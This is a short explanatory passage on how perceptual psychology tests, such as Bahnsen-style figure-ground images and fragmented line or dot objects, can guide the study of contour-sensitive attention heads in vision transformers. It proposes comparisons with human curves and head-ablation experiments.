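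Even when their scores cannot settle the mechanism, perceptual tests supply hypotheses and controlled images for studying it. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads to examine, and their raw activity alone would give a researcher no reason to look for sensitivity to continuous edges. That idea came from Gestalt psychology. Psychologists have also spent a century designing images that separate one cue from others. The symmetric columns in the figure-ground study follow a design that Bahnsen published in 1928. Without rotated patches or notched darts, a researcher could find heads that become active for objects but would have little idea which property of the objects mattered.

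These tests also allow a more detailed comparison of people and networks than a single score does. Tartaglini and Lepori measured how a head's attention declines as an edge moves out of line. Experimenters could measure how well people detect the same edges at the same displacements, then compare the shapes of the two curves. A match would still be indirect evidence, but a clear mismatch would count against the idea that the head works like human contour integration.

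Researchers could then use the fragmented objects of Lonnqvist and colleagues to test whether a classifier uses such heads for recognition. They could measure how removing the continuity heads from a transformer trained on ImageNet changes its accuracy on objects drawn with line segments and with dots, and remove randomly chosen heads as a control. If the heads help by linking aligned fragments, removing them should lower accuracy mainly on segments. If accuracy fell equally on both, the heads would matter for recognising these pictures in general, and the higher accuracy on segments would need another explanation.
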